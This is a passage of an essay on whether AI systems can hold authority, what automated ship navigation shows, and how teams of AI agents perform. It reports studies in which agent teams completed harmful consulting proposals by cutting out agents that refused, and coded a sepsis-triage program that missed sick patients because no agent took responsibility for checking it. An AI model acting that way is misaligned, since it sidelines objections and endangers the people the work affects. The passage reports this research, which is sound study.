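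Andon Labs, which had helped Anthropic set up the shop, later gave its own agents more freedom. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that the founders signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card. The website of the shop, Andon Market, describes it as "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". But the founders signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

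In Stockholm, Mona arranged electricity, internet and a food permit (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*), then advertised for staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but seemed to be struggling to make a profit and had less than $5,000 left. Mona had the permits and contracts it needed, so its difficulties at the time came more from running a café than from a lack of authority.

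### Results that anyone can check

Some results require hardly any authority. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere. The rule's inverse, which turns (u, v) into (u − v², v), is of the same kind. The conjecture was that every rule whose determinant is a nonzero constant has such an inverse.

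By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and verifies that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians could accept the result without trusting Fable or deciding whether it could be an author.

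Much the same was true of a puzzle in cryptography. Several widely used American standards rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected they hid a weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone who runs the generator from the right starting point gets the same numbers. Each seed is 160 bits long, so trying every second in ten years as a starting point would give less than one chance in 10³⁹ of matching a given seed by luck. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

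These discoveries still needed computers and somebody to publish them. Acting on them can also require authority, because only a standards body can change its standard. But even checking a claim like "this compound slows kidney disease" requires patients, doctors and permission. An AI system without such authority and access could therefore transform mathematics while making much slower progress in medicine.

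### Borrowing somebody else's standing

An AI system may not need standing of its own if it can use somebody else's. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, and a drug company could apply to run a trial that an AI system had designed. This is mostly true for ordinary business. Under a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. The companies are the parties, and the software acts for them.

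Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software might not even need a human owner. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can write most of its rules. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, writes into the founding agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, gives the company some property, and resigns. The company can still own things and sign contracts, but the program now controls it.

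The model law for LLCs dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern thought the founding agreement could override that rule, but other lawyers doubt that courts would accept a company with no members. One proposed workaround is for two companies to own each other. Even if this works legally, the company will have trouble operating without people. The US tax authority requires the name of a responsible human before it issues the tax number that a company usually needs for a bank account. Cryptocurrency would let the program hold money without a bank, but somebody still has to supply the computers it runs on.

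Borrowing authority works less well when the law requires a particular person's judgement. It matters little who types a company's order for paper, but a judge who signs whatever sentence a program suggests has lent the program the power to sentence, and has arguably stopped doing the job. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS, but not to let the score determine the sentence.

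### What the lender can take back

Whoever grants authority or access can usually withdraw it. A court can freeze a company's assets, a hospital can close an account, and Andon Labs can cancel Luna's card in minutes. When an Anthropic employee persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague had been elected chief executive, the people running the project took back control and reinstated the agent they had chosen. Obligations to other people last longer. If Andon Labs switched Luna off tomorrow, the company would still have a lease and two employees.

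Withdrawal gets harder as people come to depend on the system. Suppose an insurer has 40 people who each settle 20 claims a day. AI agents take over 90 per cent of the 800 daily claims, and the company keeps four people. If a regulator then orders the company to switch the agents off, 720 claims a day will go unsettled. After 20 working days the backlog will be 14,400 claims, which the original 40 people would need 18 days to clear even if no new ones arrived. The regulator has the same legal power as before, but using it now hurts thousands of customers.

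The regulator could keep the power usable by making the insurer retain enough trained staff for urgent claims and rehearse a shutdown every year. This costs money, and a company whose agents have worked well for years will be tempted to cut the expense. Official records create a similar difficulty, because if Albania withdrew Diella's seal over a fault, it would have to decide whether documents that already carry it are still valid.

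### Whether AI should hold authority

The best argument for giving AI authority is that people often use theirs badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used past cases to estimate what would happen if an algorithm decided which defendants in New York City to release before trial. They estimated that it could reduce failures such as missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without more failures. Judges could get some of this benefit by using the algorithm as an adviser, but they would lose it whenever they overruled good advice. Rama similarly argued that software deciding tenders would have nothing to gain from a bribe.

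The people who build and instruct the software may still take bribes, so the investigation in Albania matters even though it doesn't concern Diella's contract. Opponents of AI authority also point out that a court can remove or punish a corrupt official, but switching off a program punishes nobody. If every court relied on the same model, a defendant's appeal would probably fail for the same reason as the original defence.

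Keeping a human in charge does not remove these problems if the human approves everything. A judge with five minutes for each case and a score on the screen may follow the score almost every time, despite the Wisconsin court's ruling. The case for AI authority is strongest where somebody can spot a bad decision quickly and undo it. A city that let software grant outdoor seating permits could correct most mistakes by moving some tables. Nobody can give a prisoner back three years, so before a court hands over sentencing, it should want far better evidence and a human judge with the time and power to overturn the result.

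## What happened when machines took over the ship's fix

In the navigation teams Hutchins watched, several people took about three minutes to fix a ship's position. A satellite receiver now does it every second, and an electronic chart shows the result. Ship navigation is therefore a good test of whether a machine can take over work that once seemed to need a crew.

### From landmarks to satellites

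The satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver on the ship compares the time in each signal with its own clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a signal that takes 0.07 seconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. The ship must be somewhere on a sphere of that radius around the satellite, much as a bearing showed that it was somewhere on a line.

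The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, and if it is a millionth of a second fast, every satellite seems 300 metres too far away. For each satellite,

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, the ship's three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs four satellites. A fifth provides a check, as the third landmark did. If one satellite is faulty, no single position will fit all five distances, and a suitable receiver can warn the crew. With a sixth, it can usually work out which satellite to ignore, whereas the plotter could not tell from a triangle alone which bearing was wrong.

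| Step on the old bridge | What does it now | Who keeps that working |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing landmarks | The receiver selects satellites | Satellite operators |
| Sighting a landmark and reading its bearing | The receiver times radio signals | Satellite operators and receiver makers |
| Phoning in the number, repeating it and logging it | A data cable and an electronic log | Equipment makers and standards bodies |
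| Drawing lines on the chart | Software calculates the position and displays it | Software companies and chart offices |
| Working out the speed and the next position | Software | Software companies |
| Comparing the depth with the chart | An echo sounder measures the depth, but often nobody compares it | The ship's officers and chart offices |
| Judging the triangle | The receiver checks that the satellites agree, but nobody checks the result against the surroundings unless an officer does | The ship's officers |

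Much of the work has moved ashore. The US military runs the GPS satellites, and national chart offices survey the seabed and issue corrections. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, sets standards for the equipment. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) lists revised standards for receivers that use BeiDou, China's satellite system, and guidelines for maintaining navigation software. Hutchins's crew also relied on surveyors and printers, but an officer on a modern bridge cannot look at a satellite's clock the way that crew could look at a lighthouse.

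The old method also made errors visible. Hutchins wrote that navigators generally grew more anxious as the triangle formed by the bearings on the chart got bigger. The ship's symbol on an electronic chart usually looks the same whether the position is accurate to within ten metres or wrong by several miles. Crews can still take bearings as a check, but they no longer have to look outside to get a position. A ship without bearing takers has also lost the beginner's job in which future plotters learned what a bad bearing looks like.

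### The *Royal Majesty*

In 1995 the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* plotted their position by hand every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the positions from a satellite receiver that had lost its signal. The antenna cable had come loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda with 1,509 people on board, and the ship ran aground about 33 and a half hours later. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why so many apparent safeguards failed.

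The ship ended up 17 miles off course, an average drift of only half a knot. The autopilot had a loud alarm that sounded when its own dead reckoning differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. At half a knot, the ship would have drifted that far in about 13 minutes. But the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, so both positions came from the same compass and speed log, and they agreed until the ship reached the shoal.

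The receiver did mark its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for the mark. They had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank data or stop sending. The receiver also chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main controls. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

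Other checks could have revealed the error:

- **Loran.** The backup receiver gave the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. At a steady drift, the ship would already have been about 14 miles off course. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.
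- **Depth.** The officers normally set an alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. It was still on the harbour setting of zero. At 3 metres, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.
- **Radar.** The second officer had the radar on its 6-mile range. The 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket.
- **Lookouts.** They reported unfamiliar red lights and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.

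The lookouts reported what they saw, but the officer with the authority to respond believed the screen. The NTSB thought the officers might have decided they did not need a second source because the equipment had worked well for three and a half years. They had also come to rely on the autopilot's alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver's status. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, but no one had tested his understanding of the system. The manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that worked perfectly.

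The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. A better receiver would not have solved all of these problems. But software could have done some of the checking, and an autopilot that compared GPS with Loran might have prevented the accident.

### The *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The title of the NTSB's report gives the causes it identified: *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The accident began with the crew losing track of which station was steering the ship, not with a wrong position.

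The helmsman had been controlling both the rudder and the engines. The captain saw that this was too much for one person and ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the engines. While making the change on a touch screen, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman then found that the ship no longer responded, and reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked the whole time.

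The rudder had been slightly to the right to hold the ship's course. The transfer centred it, and the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman at first slowed only the left propeller, because the two propellers' controls were not linked. This made the ship turn left faster. The crew regained control of the steering about three minutes after reporting it lost, too late to avoid the tanker.

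The captain had earlier put the steering into a backup mode that lacked a safeguard against this kind of transfer. The NTSB found that the touch screen's design made such mistakes more likely and that the written procedures did not explain how to move control between stations (findings reprinted in PassageMaker). The Navy's investigation found that some of the sailors at the controls had come temporarily from another ship with a different steering system. USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017) reports that the Navy concluded the collision was avoidable.

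The Naval Safety Command counts 14 people on watch on the bridge, including the captain, but the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports that some of them did not know a collision was coming until it happened. A change on a touch screen is much harder to notice from across the room than somebody taking hold of a wheel. According to Riviera, the Navy decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones after the NTSB's report.

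### Whether shipping became safer

Nobody investigates the voyages on which a satellite receiver kept a ship off the rocks, and the overall record is much better than these two accidents suggest. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, down from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s, even though the world's fleet grew over that period.

Electronic navigation can't explain the whole fall in ship losses. The totals include ships lost to fires and storms, and shipbuilding, weather forecasts, inspections and safety rules changed over the same years. A Norwegian risk assessment for the IMO in the 2000s used a model to forecast that electronic charts could prevent roughly a third of groundings. The evidence is still consistent with a large improvement in safety, along with some new kinds of accident, and it gives no reason to think that ships were safer when crews plotted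 their positions by hand.

### False positions and jammed signals

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach a ship, so a nearby transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. A more sophisticated transmitter can spoof them, imitating the signals so that receivers calculate a false position. In June 2017, receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport. In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Persian Gulf.

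A crew will usually notice jamming if the equipment gives a clear warning. Spoofing is harder to detect because well-made false signals agree with one another, so they pass the receiver's own test. The equivalent on a paper chart would be position lines that cross in a tiny triangle in the wrong place. The crew can still catch spoofing with a radar distance, a depth or a bearing on a lighthouse, since none of these comes from a satellite.

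In May 2026 the IMO adopted a new system for ships to report their positions by radio, and it expects the system to come into force in 2028. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026) says the system adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. This should make it harder to send a report in another ship's name. But a ship whose receiver was picking up false signals could still send an authenticated report that gives the wrong position.

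### A captain who may be ashore

At the same meeting, the IMO adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries do not have to apply it. The IMO plans to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, though several delegations thought 2036 was more realistic.

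| Task | What software may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the voyage | Draw up the route | The master checks and approves it |
| Steering and avoiding collisions | Decide what to do and do it | Somebody can override it immediately |
| Keeping watch | Monitor the surroundings and raise alarms | Qualified people supervise, on board or ashore |
| Helping people in distress | Operate some of the equipment | The master has the duty to help |
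| Command | Advise | One human master is responsible at any time |

Under the code, the master, or captain, may work from a control centre on land but must be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. Two places must never control the ship at once, and both must clearly show which one has control. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lacked this information, although their two stations were side by side.

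Even if a ship keeps a human master, the master may not be able to do the job. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. The code requires all three, but it also expects people to supervise systems that seldom need them, which the NTSB found in 1997 that people do badly. The code also leaves open who is legally liable when something goes wrong.

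The IMO planned to start designing a trial period for the code in December 2026. Leite Neves da Luz argues that the trial should test poor connections, changes of command and attempts to override the software under time pressure, as well as counting voyages without accidents. This is sensible because an uneventful voyage shows little about whether a master ashore could have taken control in time.

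### How much of the crew's work the machine absorbed

A receiver took over the crew's calculation, but it has nothing like a bearing taker or a plotter inside it, because its designers found a method that did not need them. So when people need a team for a task, that is weak evidence that a machine will need one.

The new method still depends on a large organisation, but most of it is on land and serves millions of users. Software has taken over some of the checking and could take over more, for example by comparing satellite positions with radar and depth readings. But a human master remains responsible for as long as governments require one, however good the software becomes.

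Finding a ship's position was unusually easy to hand over to machines because the task has one right answer, which the crew can check against a lighthouse or a shoal. Much of an organisation's work, such as deciding which research to fund, has no such test.

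## Whether AI can contain or run a whole organisation

A satellite receiver replaced the ship's navigation team by using a method that needs no team. Nobody has found a comparable method for running a hospital or choosing which research to fund, but an AI developer could try to copy the organisations that do this work now. An office's roles, procedures and artifacts consist largely of information, which a computer can store. One AI system might learn all of this information well enough to need no colleagues, or copies of the system might fill every role. Chalmers made a shorter version of this argument when he answered Heylighen that AI can simply build in bodies and culture.

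### Taking the group inward

Hutchins thought that people do something similar when they learn. In *Cognition in the Wild*, he quoted the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that every higher mental function starts outside the learner: "It was first a social relation between two people." Suppose an experienced plotter asks a novice, after every fix, whether the new position is a plausible distance from the last one. A few weeks later the novice, working alone, asks the same question aloud. Eventually the novice makes the check silently, by glancing at the gap between the two marks.

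Shalizi thought Hutchins should have left Vygotsky's claim alone. It treats "external" and "social" as the same thing, but a walker who marks a trail with pebbles uses something external without involving anyone else. Shalizi was sure that Vygotsky counted recognising a face as a higher mental function, and it makes little sense to say that two people once did this between them. People also need a lot of mental machinery to take part in any conversation, so they can't have got all of it from earlier conversations. Hutchins wondered whether some mental processes had never been social, but admitted that nobody could identify one without knowing how much a process may change when a person internalises it. Shalizi answered that only historical evidence could show where a process began, and that Hutchins had not looked for any, even for position-fixing.

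These are good objections to a theory of how all minds develop, but the argument about AI depends only on a learner being able to take in some of what a group does, and the novice plotter is an example of this. Even a sailor who had mastered every job on the bridge couldn't sight landmarks from both sides of the ship at once, because learning a team's procedure doesn't give one person the team's extra eyes, hands and hours. An AI system could get those by running more copies of itself.

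### A workforce of copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many fields. He expected such a system to do best on problems that split into parts its members can work on at the same time. He thought the members might become a single mind if they were integrated enough. Software would suit this arrangement better than people do, because a developer could quickly copy a program, give every copy the same goal and move memories between copies.

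Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines workers who are computer emulations of particular human brains. Employers would make enormous numbers of copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and a typical copy would run about a thousand times faster than a human. A worker with a short task could make a copy that does the task and then ends or retires. A lawyer with twenty contracts to read could make twenty copies, one for each contract. They would finish in the time it takes to read one contract, but the lawyer would know only what the copies wrote down. Hanson's workers would keep their human personalities, so their firms would still have managers and office politics.

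Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) goes further and assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A firm could then copy its best engineer a million times, or a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could review every product and answer every customer. They would pass what they learned back to a central model, through summaries or direct changes to its weights. They would also exchange internal representations instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding. Because companies consist of people, good ones don't reproduce and take over the economy, a point Patel borrows from the essayist Gwern Branwen. An AI firm could copy itself, including its culture, so the best-organised firms would spread.

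Patel was only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. The argument is strongest on copying, since developers already run many copies of each model, though every copy has the same blind spots. Merging is harder because the central model would have so much to read. If a million copies each wrote a 500-word summary every day, it would have to read 500 million words and work out which of them mattered. Human chief executives rely on filtered reports for the same reason. Patel proposes giving the central model far more computing power, perhaps $100 billion worth a year.

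Patel expects profits and losses to remain an outside check on whether the firm's plans worked, although shareholders might understand very little of what it was doing. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives people a larger role. Its first companies without human workers are mostly gimmicks. The arrangement that succeeds has AI managers, a human board and human employees for tasks that suit people.

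### Several voices in one model

A developer might not need several copies of a model if one model can already play several parts. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for signs of this in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four non-reasoning models. Another model read the steps and counted passages that resembled conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, or a disagreement.

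DeepSeek-R1's steps were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of the ordinary model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The researchers controlled for text length, so the differences are not simply due to the reasoning models writing more.

In a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, they also found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while weakening it lowered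 accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

In a training experiment, a small model received rewards only for correct answers and the right format, yet it began to question and contradict itself more often. Other models trained first on worked solutions, written either as dialogues between characters or in a single voice, and then on the puzzle game. After 40 steps of training, the model that started with dialogues solved about 38 per cent of puzzles, while the one that started with single-voice solutions solved 28 per cent. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

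James Evans, who took part in this research, later wrote with two colleagues that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. That claim is too strong, because the experiment on surprise shows causation only in one small model playing one arithmetic game, and the explanation of the large models' advantage rests on correlations. In that experiment, strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimated that checking and similar habits accounted for roughly a fifth of the gain, but their estimate depends on whether another model counted those habits correctly.

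It is also doubtful that the voices divide any labour. On a ship's bridge, the bearing takers see things the plotter can't, several people work at once, and a new plotter can take over without anyone else changing. The same weights produce all the voices in a model's text, from the same words and one at a time. The model that judged the text could separate the speakers in real debates fairly well, assigning 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But this doesn't show whether text that reads like two people came from two separate processes, since one novelist can write dialogue for several characters. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether they found a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion.

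The result does fit the modest version of Vygotsky's idea. People raise objections for each other, and a single system can apparently learn to raise them for itself. Researchers could test whether the separate voices matter by rewriting each dialogue in one voice while keeping every objection and check. If models learned equally well from both versions, the benefit would come from the objections and checks rather than the separate voices.

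### One agent or several at the same cost

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so a team may win only because it used more. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same budget of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning. Each question required linking several facts, for example to find the birthplace of the director of a prize-winning film. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39.0 per cent correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The best of five team designs, a debate, scored 38.0 per cent. Several team designs beat the single agent with 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to produce much useful reasoning.

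Tran and Kiela also explain why a single agent should have an advantage. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that team members pass on. Somebody writes M from C, so M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of a company's accounts, for example, can't contain more information about the company than the accounts themselves, but a reader who gets lost in the accounts may learn more from the summary. Models also overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent when this happens. The argument assumes that the single agent starts with everything the team knows, so it doesn't cover teams whose members collect different information.

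Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on tasks that do require them to collect information and act on it. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team design, again with matched budgets. The percentages below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
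|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9 per cent for one agent to 63.1 per cent for a team with a coordinator, because members could study company filings, news and other sources at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps had to be done in order. To make a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it in three turns. In a team, one member researched the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

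The small differences for software and typed commands could be chance, since each combination attempted only 20 problems. The models also date from 2025. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that a better model has less need of a team for the same task. But people will probably give better models harder tasks.

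Teams and single agents can also be fairly compared on speed. A hundred agents working for a day may cost as much as one agent working for a hundred days, but a company in a hurry would prefer the hundred. Larger teams have more to coordinate, though. Frederick Brooks, who managed software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. The number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 28 in a team of eight to 120 in a team of sixteen. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents building web applications. Token use per agent, which measures the cost of the work and not its quality, was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones.

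### When copies fail to work together

Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of AI teams into 14 kinds in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), most of which a manager of people would recognise. They fall into three classes. Some come from the design of the system, such as when an agent keeps working after it should have stopped. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's message. The rest come from poor checking of the finished work.

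Identical agents also tend to make the same choice when they need to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine copies of the same model that had to spread their requests over shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups of a model called Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when every copy saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.3 when each copy saw a different number. Sol requested one option, labelled A, almost equally often overall either way, but the different numbers spread those requests more evenly among the groups. Gemini improved in much the same way, while a third model, Haiku, always chose A.

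A team of AI agents can also do its task well and still behave less ethically than a single agent would. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the ethical guidelines less closely. In the consulting tasks, when some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them. Bypassing the agents who refused explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

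*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens. In its main task, agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents are told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which is impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to choose how many cases to miss to save money.

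In the team version, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder, with the same model in every role. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So developers can't assume that a better model will make a safer team.

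According to another model that read the transcripts, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did. They were therefore less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. They call this diffusion of responsibility, which is how psychologists explain why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. These behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

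Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with power to change anybody's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. The safety lead watches the whole operation, as the evaluator did on Hutchins's ships, but can also fix the code.

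All of these agents had a common goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different person. In each of four settings, the agents shared one thing: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. A single coordinator that served everyone got better results in all four than a team whose members could message each other. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

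In the group orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Somebody almost always sent this request to the agent that completed the order, but the agent received it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers then reran failed attempts with a rule that an agent had to read its messages before completing an order. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the rule. Putting a lead in charge of completing the order made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget.

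These results count against Patel's hope that copies will rarely misunderstand each other, at least for present agents that communicate in words. Exchanging internal representations might make messages clearer, but it wouldn't help an agent that acts before the message arrives. A single coordinator avoids the problem by having all the information from the start. This stops working when there is more information than one agent can use well, or when the people involved don't want to share an agent.

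### A proof with one human collaborator

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a much more impressive piece of teamwork, on number systems in which a number can factorise in more than one way. An ordinary whole number is a product of primes in only one way. If we also allow the square root of −5, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians describe how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system with a finite object called its class group.

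In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. Among other things, they predicted that the class groups of systems formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1. Every group has 1, 5, 25 or some higher power of 5 such elements, so an average of 2 means that at most a quarter of the groups have more than one. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for third powers in 1971, but nobody had proved the one for fifth powers.

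Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the argument came from Cogentic, DeepMind's internal multi-agent system. The Chinese news report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (新智元, 2026) adds that Cogentic and a second set of agents, Aletheia2, ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of the 191-page main paper and its companion in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

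A team of AI agents working with one mathematician proved something that human mathematicians had failed to prove for more than fifty years. Nobody has reported giving a single agent the same computing power, so how much the teamwork contributed is unclear. Pagano's guidance may also have mattered a great deal, especially if it included choosing the problem or recognising a promising approach.

The proof does suggest that teams of agents can be trusted with long work when a computer can check every step. In a formal proof, the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow, whichever agent wrote it and even if no other agent checks it. In the sepsis task, no coder was responsible for checking that the whole program was safe, so often nobody did. Most organisations also have no automatic check on their work as a whole.

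### Organisation without human members

Evidence that AI agents need organisation does not show that they need human colleagues. If a company of AI agents settled insurance claims better than any human office, but only while it kept its roles and records, Hutchins would be right about organisation. Heylighen would be wrong, at least for insurance claims, that the organisation has to include people.

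The sepsis experiment is a small example of how organisation can matter, because giving one agent a new role made a large difference even though every agent was a copy of the same model. But the Minecraft results suggest that organisation matters less for some tasks than people who study human teams might expect.

People still designed these teams, writing the roles, noticing the failures and working out remedies. A remedy that worked in one setting did little in another. An AI organisation that did all its own daily work would still depend on people if it had to wait for them to redesign it. But designing a team is a task too, and agents could try different arrangements and keep whichever scored best. It is much less certain that they can do this well without a reliable score. Even an organisation that ran itself well would have to rely on human authority for contracts and permits.

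### What the manual leaves out

Patel expects copies to keep their tacit knowledge intact, which is right for anything the model has already learned. A developer can copy a skill that nobody can describe, because the skill is in the weights, whereas the laser builders Collins studied had to visit a working laboratory or hire somebody from one. The difficulty is getting the organisation's knowledge into the model first.

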